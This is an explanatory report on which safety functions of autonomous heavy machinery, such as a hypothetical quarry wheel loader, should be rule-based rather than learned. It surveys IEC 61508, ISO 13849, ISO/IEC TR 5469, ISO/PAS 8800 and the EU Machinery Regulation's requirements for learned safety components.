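# Which safety functions in autonomous machinery should remain rule-based rather than learned

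## Safety functions, and the difference between rule-based and learned control

Autonomous machinery is heavy equipment that drives, digs, lifts or hauls with no operator at the controls. It includes haul trucks in mines, wheel loaders in quarries, tractors, cranes and lorries. Canadian Mining Journal's *Volvo crosses 3M tonnes of autonomous haulage* describes a Norwegian quarry where nine driverless trucks carry stone to a crusher along a five-kilometre route.

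Autonomous machines need work functions, such as following the route, filling the bucket and tipping the load, and safety functions that keep people from being hurt. Engineers have traditionally designed the safety functions by hand, as relay circuits, hydraulic valves or short programs. The work functions are increasingly learned. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, is trained on data or in simulation until its commands are good enough. It is an open question in engineering and in law which safety functions, if any, may also be learned.

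### What a safety function consists of

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for safety-related electronics. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces its definition of a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is acceptably controlled. Often this means the machine is stopped, but a loader that brakes hard with a full bucket overhead can tip forward. Because the definition ties each function to one hazard, a machine has a list of safety functions rather than a single one.

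The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, divides a safety function into a sensor, a logic solver that decides what to do, and a final element that acts. The IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel whose valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A gauge measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with 2.6 bar, and the valve opens if the pressure has reached that limit. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows the same chain and labels the controller "If.. do". The label describes rule-based logic in its simplest form, a condition and a command that a person wrote.

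Each part of the chain can be rule-based or learned separately. For example, a neural network may find a person in a camera image, while a written rule compares the person's distance with the stopping distance and a spring closes the brake. People who argue about "AI in safety functions" without saying which part they mean can easily misunderstand each other.

### A loader in a quarry

A hypothetical autonomous wheel loader with ordinary equipment digs blasted rock from a quarry face and tips it into trucks. Surveyors and mechanics sometimes enter its area on foot. Its task controller, which steers, drives and moves the boom, is learned and is not a safety function. Six protective layers surround the controller.

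| Layer | Hazard | Sensing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Driving too fast to stop in time | Wheel-speed sensors | Compare the speed with the limit for the zone | Reduce drive, then brake |
| Obstacle stop | Running into a person or an object | Laser scanners, radar or cameras | Compare the distance with the stopping distance | Brake to standstill |
| Tip-over protection | Overturning on a slope or with a raised load | Tilt, boom-angle and load sensors | Compare the posture with stability limits | Restrict speed, steering and boom height |
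| Loss-of-signal stop | Driving on when the site can no longer reach the machine | Radio receiver | Count the time since the last valid message | Brake to standstill |
| Emergency stop | Any danger that a person notices | A button and the hand that presses it | Open a circuit | Cut the drive and brake |
| Spring-applied brake | Rolling away when power fails | None | None | A spring clamps the brake once pressure drops |

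Some designs gather several of these layers into a supervisor, a rule-based component that checks the learned controller's commands and limits or overrides them.

The functions in the bottom rows of the table involve very little computation. Hydraulic pressure holds the spring-applied brake open, so the brake closes whenever pressure is lost, whether through a burst hose, a dead engine or a deliberate command. Emergency-stop circuits apply the same idea electrically. In the example circuits in IFA (2017), from the occupational-safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, a power switch stays closed only while current flows. Pressing the button or breaking a wire interrupts the current, and the switch opens. IFA classes the emergency stop as a measure that complements the safeguarding of a danger zone, since in a quarry, for example, somebody has to notice the danger and be within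 reach of a button.

Written rules need a written specification first. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849, the main standard for machine controls, lists what such a specification must contain. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from the same German insurers, the list includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active, what happens when energy fails, and the conditions for a restart. For the loader's obstacle stop, an engineer would have to state how near an object may come, how many milliseconds may pass before the brakes engage, and who may release the machine afterwards. The specification must also rank functions that can conflict. When the bucket is high and loaded, for example, the obstacle stop requires full braking while tip-over protection may require gentle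 braking. The standard requires a review of the specification before design begins.

### How dependable the function must be

What a safety function does is separate from how reliably it must do it. In the IEC's example, the function is to open a valve at 2.6 bar, and the required reliability is "SIL 2". A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 defined in IEC 61508, with 4 the strictest. Machine builders more often use the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849, which runs from a to e.

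A risk assessment determines the required performance level. IFA reduces the ISO 13849 method to three questions: whether the possible injury is reversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they can still get out of the way. An injury from being run over by a loader is clearly irreversible. The other two answers depend on how often the surveyors come to the site and how fast the machine moves.

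Both scales are based on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. The performance level limits below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a supplier's manual, and the pairing with SILs follows IFA.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
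| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours | none | 4 |

Machinery does not use SIL 4. Functions needed less than once a year, as in many chemical plants, have a different measure, the probability of failing when needed. On this measure, a SIL 2 function cuts the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

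In one example, IFA calculates 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL d, for an earth-moving machine whose control signals travel over a data bus to hydraulic valves. At that rate, a single machine would run for about 1.8 million hours between such failures, and a thousand machines working 4,000 hours a year each would together have about two a year. A dangerous failure is not itself an accident, because the safety function can be out of action for some time before anyone needs it.

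The figure covers the whole chain and is the sum of what each part contributes. In another of IFA's examples, three light barriers and their relay contribute 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ and the power switch behind them 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The sum of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ just reaches PL c. A slightly less favourable assumption about how often someone crosses the beams raises the sum to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the function drops to PL b. The same arithmetic will apply to a neural network that does the sensing for the loader's obstacle stop. If the network alone uses up the allowance, a better brake cannot bring the function back within it.

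### Redundancy, and what it cannot catch

Because parts wear out, designers duplicate them. An emergency stop in IFA's collection with one button contact and one power switch comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Another circuit, with two contacts, a monitoring module and two separate ways of removing power from the motor, comes to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, about a fifth as many. *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), from DGUV Test, the insurers' testing and certification arm, calls the aim of two-channel design single-fault safety, meaning that when one channel fails, the other still works, and the system detects the fault and goes to a safe state.

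Two channels help only if they do not fail together. Dirt, overheating or a short circuit can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a cloud of dust can block two cameras on the same mast. ISO 13849 addresses this with a points system. Designers earn points for measures such as physically separating the channels, protecting against overvoltage and using different technologies in each channel, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

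The failures discussed so far are random failures, in which a sound part degrades. A systematic failure is in the system from the start or enters it with a later change. The IEC's examples include wrong or missing requirements, software errors, electromagnetic interference and maintenance mistakes. Duplication does not protect against a wrong requirement, because both channels implement it. In the 1970s, designers concentrated on random hardware failures. The IEC now says that safety integrity levels exist because systematic failures are important, so the levels specify development methods as well as failure rates.

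Making a safety function rule-based does not by itself make it safe, because systematic failures such as a wrong or incomplete specification can still occur. The IEC cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, of 34 incidents involving conventional control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small, and because it includes only incidents, it cannot show how many sound specifications caused no trouble.

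### Where a learned controller comes from

Developers train a learned controller instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They prepare data or a simulation, choose a measure of success, and let an algorithm adjust the network's parameters until the measure stops improving. They then test the network on cases not used in training and install it. Myklebust and colleagues call this an "indirect implementation of specification", in which the requirement shapes the data and the measure of success, which in turn shape the network.

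In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of skilled operators to issue the commands they issued. In reinforcement learning, the network tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Researchers have used both methods to teach loaders to fill their buckets, and *World Modeling for Autonomous Wheel Loaders* (2023) cites examples of each. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined the two. It started from demonstrations, continued with reinforcement learning in simulation, and then ran the network on a real loader for 10 trials in wet sand and 15 in stone, with a human operator driving the machine forward.

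Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, trained networks entirely in simulation and then used them to control a five-tonne skid-steer loader. The machine swung itself up onto its two front wheels, drove in that position and set itself down gently. For comparison, the researchers built an older type of controller, which calculates each command from an explicit model of the machine. It balanced as well on the spot and was steadier in fast spins, but it lost its balance at wheel speeds that the learned controller could handle. It also could not cross undulations 75 centimetres high, which the learned controller crossed despite having trained only on flat ground. Much of the appeal of learning for the task controller is that hydraulic machines are hard to describe in equations.

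The network also became less reliable when the loader's arm was raised above the angles used in training. Those angles ranged from 29 to 31 degrees, and the network had no measurement of them. On the real machine, the swing-up worked in all 12 attempts at 31 degrees and all 11 at 28 degrees, but at 34 degrees the machine overshot in 3 of 14 attempts and came down on its bucket. The researchers attributed this to the greater inertia of the raised arm. They had prepared for falls with safeguards that did not rely on learning: a steel bar behind the machine to stop it going over backwards, wheels on the bucket, and a physical switch that enabled autonomous mode only when they needed it. The handover from the swing-up network to the balancing network also followed a written rule, which triggered it at a pitch of 30 degrees.

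### Frozen models, and why determinism is the wrong test

Once a network is in service, its developers can freeze it so that it no longer changes, or let it keep learning. Continuous learning might help a loader adapt as its tyres wear and the rock changes with the seasons, but the controller in use is then no longer the one the testers approved. DGUV Test points out that such a system would need continuous verification, and requires that continuous learning have no dangerous impact on safety functions. The frozen model is therefore the serious candidate for protective functions.

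Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that a frozen neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so the same input always produces the same output. If the network is wrong about an image once, it will be wrong about that image every time. Its errors are therefore systematic, like those of ordinary software, and the common objection that neural networks are too random for safety functions is mistaken for frozen models.

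Myklebust and colleagues list "non-deterministic output" among the typical difficulties of AI. The label fits systems that deliberately draw random numbers, but a frozen perception network mostly looks erratic because its input varies. A camera never delivers exactly the same image twice, and a small change in the light may be enough to change the network's output.

It is still possible to speak of a network's failure probability, but the chance comes from the world. Pai defines it as

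Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where x runs over all possible inputs, 1(x) equals 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. Suppose that the loader's network recognises everyone except people who are kneeling. In a quarry where one encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling person, it fails once in 10,000 encounters. Then the surveyors start setting markers in the haul road, and one encounter in 100 involves a kneeling person. The failure probability has risen a hundredfold, and nothing in the machine has changed. A failure rate for a network is thus a statement about the network and the site together. It also follows that a second copy of the network, looking at the same image, adds no protection against such an error, since both copies miss the same surveyor.

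Written software has this last weakness as well. Pai notes that the guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a rigorous process of finding and correcting errors. That process relies on a statement of the intended behaviour detailed enough to check the program against, which a trained network lacks. A reviewer can compare the rule for the loader's speed limit with the hazard analysis and find that nobody considered wet ground. Reading a network's parameters would not reveal such an omission. A careful reviewer could have noticed that the arm angle was missing from the acrobatic loader's inputs, but could not have learned from reading the network that the machine would cope at 28 degrees and fail some of the time at 34, both outside the training range.

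The useful distinction is whether people specified the behaviour in advance and can review it. Egawa and Mariani put "specifiability" first in their list of desirable properties from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. The report also sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them. Behaviour that depends on data can still be specified and reviewed. For example, an engineer can check every entry in a table of braking distances measured on gravel and see what the machine will do with it.

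Some tasks are hard to specify, whatever technology performs them. DGUV Test observes that people vary so much in appearance that nobody can fully specify in advance what a person-detecting system will have to recognise. Engineers cannot write a rule that identifies people from pixels, and forbidding neural networks would not change that. They can write a simpler rule, for example that the loader stops for anything taller than 30 centimetres within its stopping distance. A laser scanner can detect such objects without any training, but the loader will also stop for boulders and tall weeds, and it may not stop for a person lying flat.

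## How functional-safety standards classify learned components

A manufacturer normally justifies a performance level or a SIL by following the standard that defines it. Engineers wrote those standards for relays and hand-written programs, so they offer little guidance to a manufacturer who wants to use a neural network to detect people for a loader's obstacle stop. Standards committees have begun to address this by classifying AI components by how directly they affect a safety function and how far existing methods can show that they work.

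### What IEC 61508 contains on AI today

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, includes a table that grades techniques for designing software architecture at each SIL (IEC, 2010). The table makes no recommendation for or against "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1, and grades it "NR", not recommended, at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

This row covers only AI used for fault correction, although engineers often cite it as a general ban on AI. In fault correction, a program diagnoses a fault that has occurred or is developing and selects a remedy while the machine keeps running. The standard's description of the technique mentions rules derived from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s better than networks trained on images. A network that detects surveyors in front of a loader does not correct faults. A designer may also still use a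 technique marked "not recommended" after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor.

The rest of IEC 61508-3 is a greater obstacle than the row on AI. A developer has to specify what each safety function must do, derive a design from that specification, and test each module against the design. A trained network has no such specification. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, observes that the established functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it, but it does not name the ones that do.

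Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. EN 50128 listed the same fault-correction technique but was stricter, marking it "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. European standardisers plan an AI amendment to EN 50716, which suggests that the rail sector does not consider the old entry sufficient for machine learning either.

### Usage levels and technology classes

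TR 5469 presents its classification as an example and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a machine against it. It matters because the drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508 adopt its vocabulary. The document uses "AI" broadly, to cover handwritten logical rules as well as trained networks.

Every AI component receives two grades. One is the usage level, which describes how directly the component affects a safety function. The table below gives examples of the levels for the hypothetical loader.

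| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example on the loader |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network that finds people for the obstacle stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks the brake for early signs of wear |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can then make decisions automatically | An algorithm that fits a table of braking distances |
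| B2 | Helps in development, with no automatic decisions | A program that proposes test scenarios |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A digging controller that often triggers the obstacle stop |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one | A model on a separate computer that counts bucket loads |

The technology class describes what engineers can do to assure the component. They can develop and review class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. For class II, following those standards achieves only some of the required properties, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods to achieve the rest. For class III, the standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

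A single component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network are class I because a reviewer can check them like any other program. The trained model itself is more likely to be class II or III.

A trained component can still be class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, or if they extract the relationship that the algorithm found and program it themselves. The table of braking distances qualifies even if an algorithm fitted every entry. The type of algorithm does not determine the class. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees, which are known for being readable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

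The two grades together determine what a developer can do:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards, with additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the classification allows learning only during development, so the component in the machine must be a frozen model. A component can keep learning in service only at level D, where its technology class does not matter because it cannot affect the safety function.

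The verdict on class III applies only "at the time of publication", so an unchanged component can move to class II if someone develops suitable methods for it. The document is not entirely consistent about class III. According to its table, class III has no known methods, but a later passage on statistical evaluation includes error statistics as part of the justification for both class II and class III technologies, without explaining how this fits with the table.

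### Three parts of the loader

The learned digging controller is not part of a safety function, so it belongs at level C or D. The example given for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate (how often a safety function has to act), as a digging controller does. Suppose the obstacle stop fails once in every 10,000 demands. If the controller drives cautiously and triggers the stop 10 times a year, the stop will fail when needed about once in 1,000 years. If it drives boldly and triggers the stop 1,000 times a year, the stop will fail about once in 10 years.

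Level D requires the controller to be segregated, and its behaviour controlled, well enough that it has no effect on the safety functions. A separate computer keeps the controller from corrupting the obstacle stop's software, but does not change how often the loader drives towards people. If the controller is a deep network of class III, it is acceptable at level D, but there is no known way to justify it at level C.

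A manufacturer could argue for level D by designing the safety functions to handle the worst driving the controller can produce. TR 5469 does not settle whether this is enough. One passage describes separating risks from a learned model's influence as a way to reach level C, and another places an additional safety system for critical controls at "Usage Level C or D". The manufacturer could also add a rule-based supervisor or a backup controller to control the learned controller's behaviour, but would still have to justify the resulting level.

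The camera-based person detector is at level A1 if it is the only sensor for the obstacle stop, since its output then determines whether the loader brakes. Its class depends on how well the manufacturer can define the task. In a single quarry, with known camera positions and compulsory high-visibility clothing, engineers may be able to list the properties the detector needs and a way to check each one, which would make it class II. A detector that has to recognise anyone in any clothing and weather may well be class III, in which case it could not be used at level A1.

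The same detector would move to usage level C if a laser scanner already met the required performance level by itself and the camera only made the loader brake earlier. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. The network could stay the same because the level would change only with how much the manufacturer relied on it. Read strictly, the table still rules out a class III detector in this role. Even a component that can only stop the machine can be dangerous, because hard braking can tip a loader with a raised load. The manufacturer would therefore have to show that the extra stops do no harm.

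The third part is a diagnostic model that learns the brake's normal pressure pattern and reports deviations. It is at level A2 when it runs inside the safety-related system without making decisions. The grading can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the calculation for PL d assumes that the model will detect most brake faults, an error in the model undermines the performance level. If the model only helps mechanics plan maintenance and the calculation does not rely on it, level C is a better fit. A straight line fitted to a few pressure readings could be class I, because an engineer can check it against the physics of the brake. A deep network for the same task would probably be class II or III.

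### The evidence for a class II component

TR 5469 uses a three-stage realisation principle to work out what evidence to collect for components that existing standards do not fully cover. The first stage is acquiring data. The second, which includes training, is inducing knowledge from the data and from what people already know. The third is processing, when the finished model turns inputs into outputs.

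At each stage, engineers choose the desirable properties, relate these to more specific topics, select detailed methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods, such as a limit on the model's estimated uncertainty. For the loader's person detector, engineers might require that the data include images of every posture in the hazard analysis. In training, they might require that the network does not merely memorise its examples, and in processing, that a slight change in the light does not alter the result.

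An overall argument then has to connect these criteria to an accepted principle for tolerable risk. One such principle, ALARP, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), compares a new system with an existing one. Developers can set out the argument as an assurance case, a structured document that links each safety claim to its evidence.

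The most concrete advice concerns test data. Developers should derive the data from the hazard analysis and be able to answer four questions, which the following list applies to kneeling surveyors:

- Does the test set include images for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis, including people kneeling on the haul road?
- Do the images cover all reasonable variations of that scenario? If every kneeling surveyor in the set appears in sunshine, the developers have introduced a bias.
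- Are there enough images, and are they diverse enough? The number depends partly on the failure probability that the detector has to achieve.
- Does the answer stay the same for images that a person would put in the same group, such as two pictures of the surveyor taken a moment apart?

Even a good answer to all four does not guarantee that training has produced the intended behaviour. Engineers usually design each protective measure in conventional safety software so that they can test it separately, but a network does not have separate measures. If developers add 5,000 images of kneeling people to correct a weakness, the new training may also change how the network responds to people who are standing, so the developers have to repeat the other tests.

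Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it reduces many results to a single number. A detector can be right about 99% of all images and wrong about nearly all images of kneeling people if the set contains few of them. TR 5469 therefore recommends several metrics, including one for misclassifications that affect safety.

Simulation can supply rare or dangerous scenes, but developers first have to validate the simulator. They need to show that it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, calculates correctly, and produces output that matches the real world. A simulator with unrealistic dust, for example, would provide little evidence about a quarry. Physical tests remain necessary, partly because they may reveal hazards nobody thought to simulate. For a complete stopping function, developers repeat the test on site and analyse the results statistically. For a network that detects people, they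 use a large database, and the target failure rate and desired confidence determine its size. The document does not resolve whether developers can collect enough data for a demanding SIL.

Evidence can also become outdated after approval. In one of the document's examples, a model determines how close a person may safely come to a machine. If the operator then increases the machine's speed, the same distance is no longer safe, even though the sensor readings are the same. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship between the input and the correct answer. Data drift is a change in the input itself, for instance when a mechanic replaces a camera with a different type. Developers need to monitor the component for both in the field and plan from the start how they will assess updates.

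Methods for explaining a network's decisions also help somewhat. A heat map can show which pixels influenced a result, and may reveal that a detector is reacting to bright jackets instead of people. The map does not justify the decision, because other layers of the network may work in ways it does not capture. TR 5469 also states that a robust architecture that can tolerate a failure is preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone.

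### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC has been preparing a third edition of its functional-safety standard that refers to AI by technology class. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), the draft of the software part on which national committees voted, mentions AI only in its scope, where it refers readers to external guidance. The IEC's draft of Part 4 defines the classes, which it calls "software technology classes". The new edition is therefore unlikely to include a chapter on how to train a safe network. The headings in an annex on "data driven systems" concern configurable parameters and software tools.

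BSI, the British standards body, published the draft scope of Part 1 for comment. The standard would apply to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. According to a note, SIL can apply to the hardware that runs class I, II or III algorithms, but the scope does not include class III software itself.

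The draft of Part 3 is worded differently. According to BSI's copy of its scope, it applies to "software technology class II and III" as well as class I, and a note refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. On its own, this wording would bring class III within the standard, but Part 3 is only for use with Part 1 and has no AI requirements that the developer of a class III component could fulfil. The difference may be an editing error. The drafts also give different locations for the definitions. Part 1 points to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, although clause 3.2.17 in the draft of Part 4 defines a way of checking software tools, and Part 3 points to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16.

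The IEC acknowledges in the draft of IEC 61508 Part 3 that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer may instead consider the target failure rate achieved once the safety function meets all the requirements of the standard, so for hand-written software, compliance takes the place of measurement. The errors of a frozen network are also systematic, but class III has no adequate set of requirements to meet, so a manufacturer has no basis for claiming a SIL.

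A supplier can correctly describe a computer as suitable for SIL 2 even if the neural network running on it has no SIL. The hardware rating concerns faults in the computer, such as a memory cell that briefly flips from 0 to 1. TR 5469 cites research that found deep neural networks fairly insensitive to such brief errors. A computer without faults still reproduces any errors the network has learned. Buyers of "SIL-rated" AI equipment therefore need to ask whether the rating covers the network or only the computer.

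### Publication status in October 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, including its row on fault correction, remains current until the third edition is published. The IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closes on 13 November 2026, according to their project entries. The 61508 Association, which nominates experts to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

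The IEC's summary of the final text of Part 1 still mentions the technology classes as a clarification of the scope, but it does not give the conditions for each class. The published standard's wording on classes II and III could therefore differ from the 2025 drafts.

TS 22440 is at an earlier stage of development and will have three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, which, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions. Part 2, the subject of BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, will give guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. According to BSI, a joint working group is writing the series, with experts from the AI committee that prepared TR 5469 and the functional-safety committee responsible for IEC 61508.

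ISO/IEC registered Part 1 in May 2024, according to its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. After that stage, the editors still have to resolve the comments and obtain approval for the final text. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first, it may refer developers of class II components to requirements that are not yet final. A manufacturer designing a person detector now can use the drafts and TR 5469 to prepare an argument, but has no finished standard to cite.

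Neither document offers a way to use a class III component in a safety function. Such a component can still steer or dig if the manufacturer keeps it at level D. This limits what a manufacturer can claim under the standards but is not a legal prohibition, since standards are voluntary in themselves and the law has its own rules for learned safety components.

The draft of Part 1 also has a gap at the lower end of the scale, because it does not cover a system that can achieve tolerable risk by itself with less than SIL 1. A manufacturer might be tempted to place a learned function there to avoid the standard. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that people working on such systems should manage requirements and versions and prove that the concept is valid, rather than just put in data and cheer when the system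 behaves well. According to the post, the group working on TS 22440 was moving in this direction.

### What the machinery and road-vehicle documents add

Machine builders usually work with ISO 13849 or IEC 62061 instead of applying IEC 61508 directly. Neither has a separate procedure for learned components. The IEC (2026) published a consolidated edition of IEC 62061 in March 2026. The changes listed in its catalogue entry include use cases for software and rules on the independence of the people who verify and validate the software. Such rules would also be useful for a neural network, because developers who test their own network may repeat the assumptions they made when collecting its training data. But the rules do not establish how a network could reach SIL 2.

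*Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021), the machinery sector's one document on machine learning, explains how to consider the hazards of machine learning in a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. It covers applications that act within specific limits and excludes those that may exceed them with unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that contain AI, such as safety-related sensors. For the loader, it could help with the hazards of the learned digging controller, provided that the controller has firm limits on speed and boom movement. A machine builder most needs help with a camera-based person detector in the obstacle stop, which the document doesn't cover.

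The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), published in December 2024. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance, which means that a system works as built but not well enough. The distinction is useful for neural networks because a detector can work as built and still miss people who kneel, which is insufficient performance rather than a malfunction like a broken camera.

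TR 5469 expressly does not present its three stages as a lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 provides one, which takes an AI component from its first requirements to its use on the road. For a driverless lorry that has to brake for pedestrians, the work would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Engineers start with the safety requirements for the braking function and derive requirements for the network, such as the distance at which it must detect a pedestrian.
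2. They specify the data, including the situations it must represent, and check its quality and completeness.
3. They select the type of network and the surrounding architecture, and add measures to control failures, for example a second sensor of another kind.
4. They train the network, verify it against its requirements, and validate it in the vehicle. They also assess the software tools they used.
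5. They analyse the remaining errors and assemble the evidence in an assurance argument.
6. After release, they monitor the lorries in operation and return to an earlier step when they find a new weakness.

The last step makes the process a cycle. For example, if lorries start to meet people on electric scooters and the training data contains none, the developers have to revise the data requirements before retraining the network. ISO describes the process as a framework for all phases of development and deployment. Developers can use it to record decisions that conventional software standards hardly mention, such as why a data set contains 2,000 night scenes instead of 200.

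ISO/PAS 8800 covers an autonomous lorry on public roads but not a wheel loader in a quarry. A loader manufacturer could still use the same sequence to develop a person detector and organise the evidence for an assessor. The manufacturer would then have to justify the performance level separately, because ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, whose integrity levels (A to D) do not convert directly to PL or SIL.

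## What the law requires when a learned component protects people

Standards are voluntary, but anyone who sells an autonomous loader in the European Union must comply with machinery law. From 20 January 2027, that law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It covers the hypothetical quarry loader and cranes mounted on lorries, but not lorries and tractors that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules.

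The Regulation defines a safety function more broadly than IEC 61508 does. A function qualifies if it serves a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk, whether or not it brings the machine to a safe state. Software can be a safety component if a supplier sells it separately to fulfil a safety function. A company that sells only a person-detection program can therefore have the legal duties of a manufacturer.

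### Two categories that need an outside assessor

Most machine builders assess their own products, document the result and attach the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. For the six categories in Part A, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists all six. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts and guards for drive shafts. The other two concern machine learning:

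- Point 5 covers safety components that carry out safety functions by means of machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has placed the system on the market separately. The notified body then assesses only that system and not the whole machine.

The adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explains the two entries in its recitals, or introductory paragraphs. Recital 54 says that self-evolving systems have characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe. Under the same recital, if a loader manufacturer buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, the loader does not need a new certificate merely because it contains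 the detector.

### Requirements for the control system

Many of the health and safety requirements in Annex III apply to every control system, whatever its technology. A hardware fault or an error in the logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, and a failed radio link must not create a hazard.

The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. The loader could in principle keep adjusting how it fills its bucket, but it could not shorten the distance at which the obstacle stop reacts.

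Under the Annex, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. Without this allowance, a literal reading of the requirement on logic errors would rule out any detector that ever misses a person.

The European Union added three requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

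- The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. Authorities can request the data to check that the machine complies with Annex III.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains inherently safe.

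Unlike the entries in Annex I, these requirements are not limited to systems that ensure safety functions, so they could apply to the loader's learned digging controller even though it does not need a notified body. A written rule that stops the loader at the edge of its digging area would be an obvious way to satisfy the first requirement, but the Annex does not specify a method.

### Autonomous mobile machinery and its human supervisor

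Annex III has further requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. If the risk assessment shows that one measure is not enough, the manufacturer must provide both. In the quarry, a fence would keep strangers out but not protect a surveyor already inside, so the loader would probably need detection as well.

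The Annex requires the detection device to detect the obstacles that matter for safety, but does not specify how. The device could be a laser scanner with a written distance rule or a camera with a neural network. A scanner that misses a person lying flat is unacceptable even if it is rule-based.

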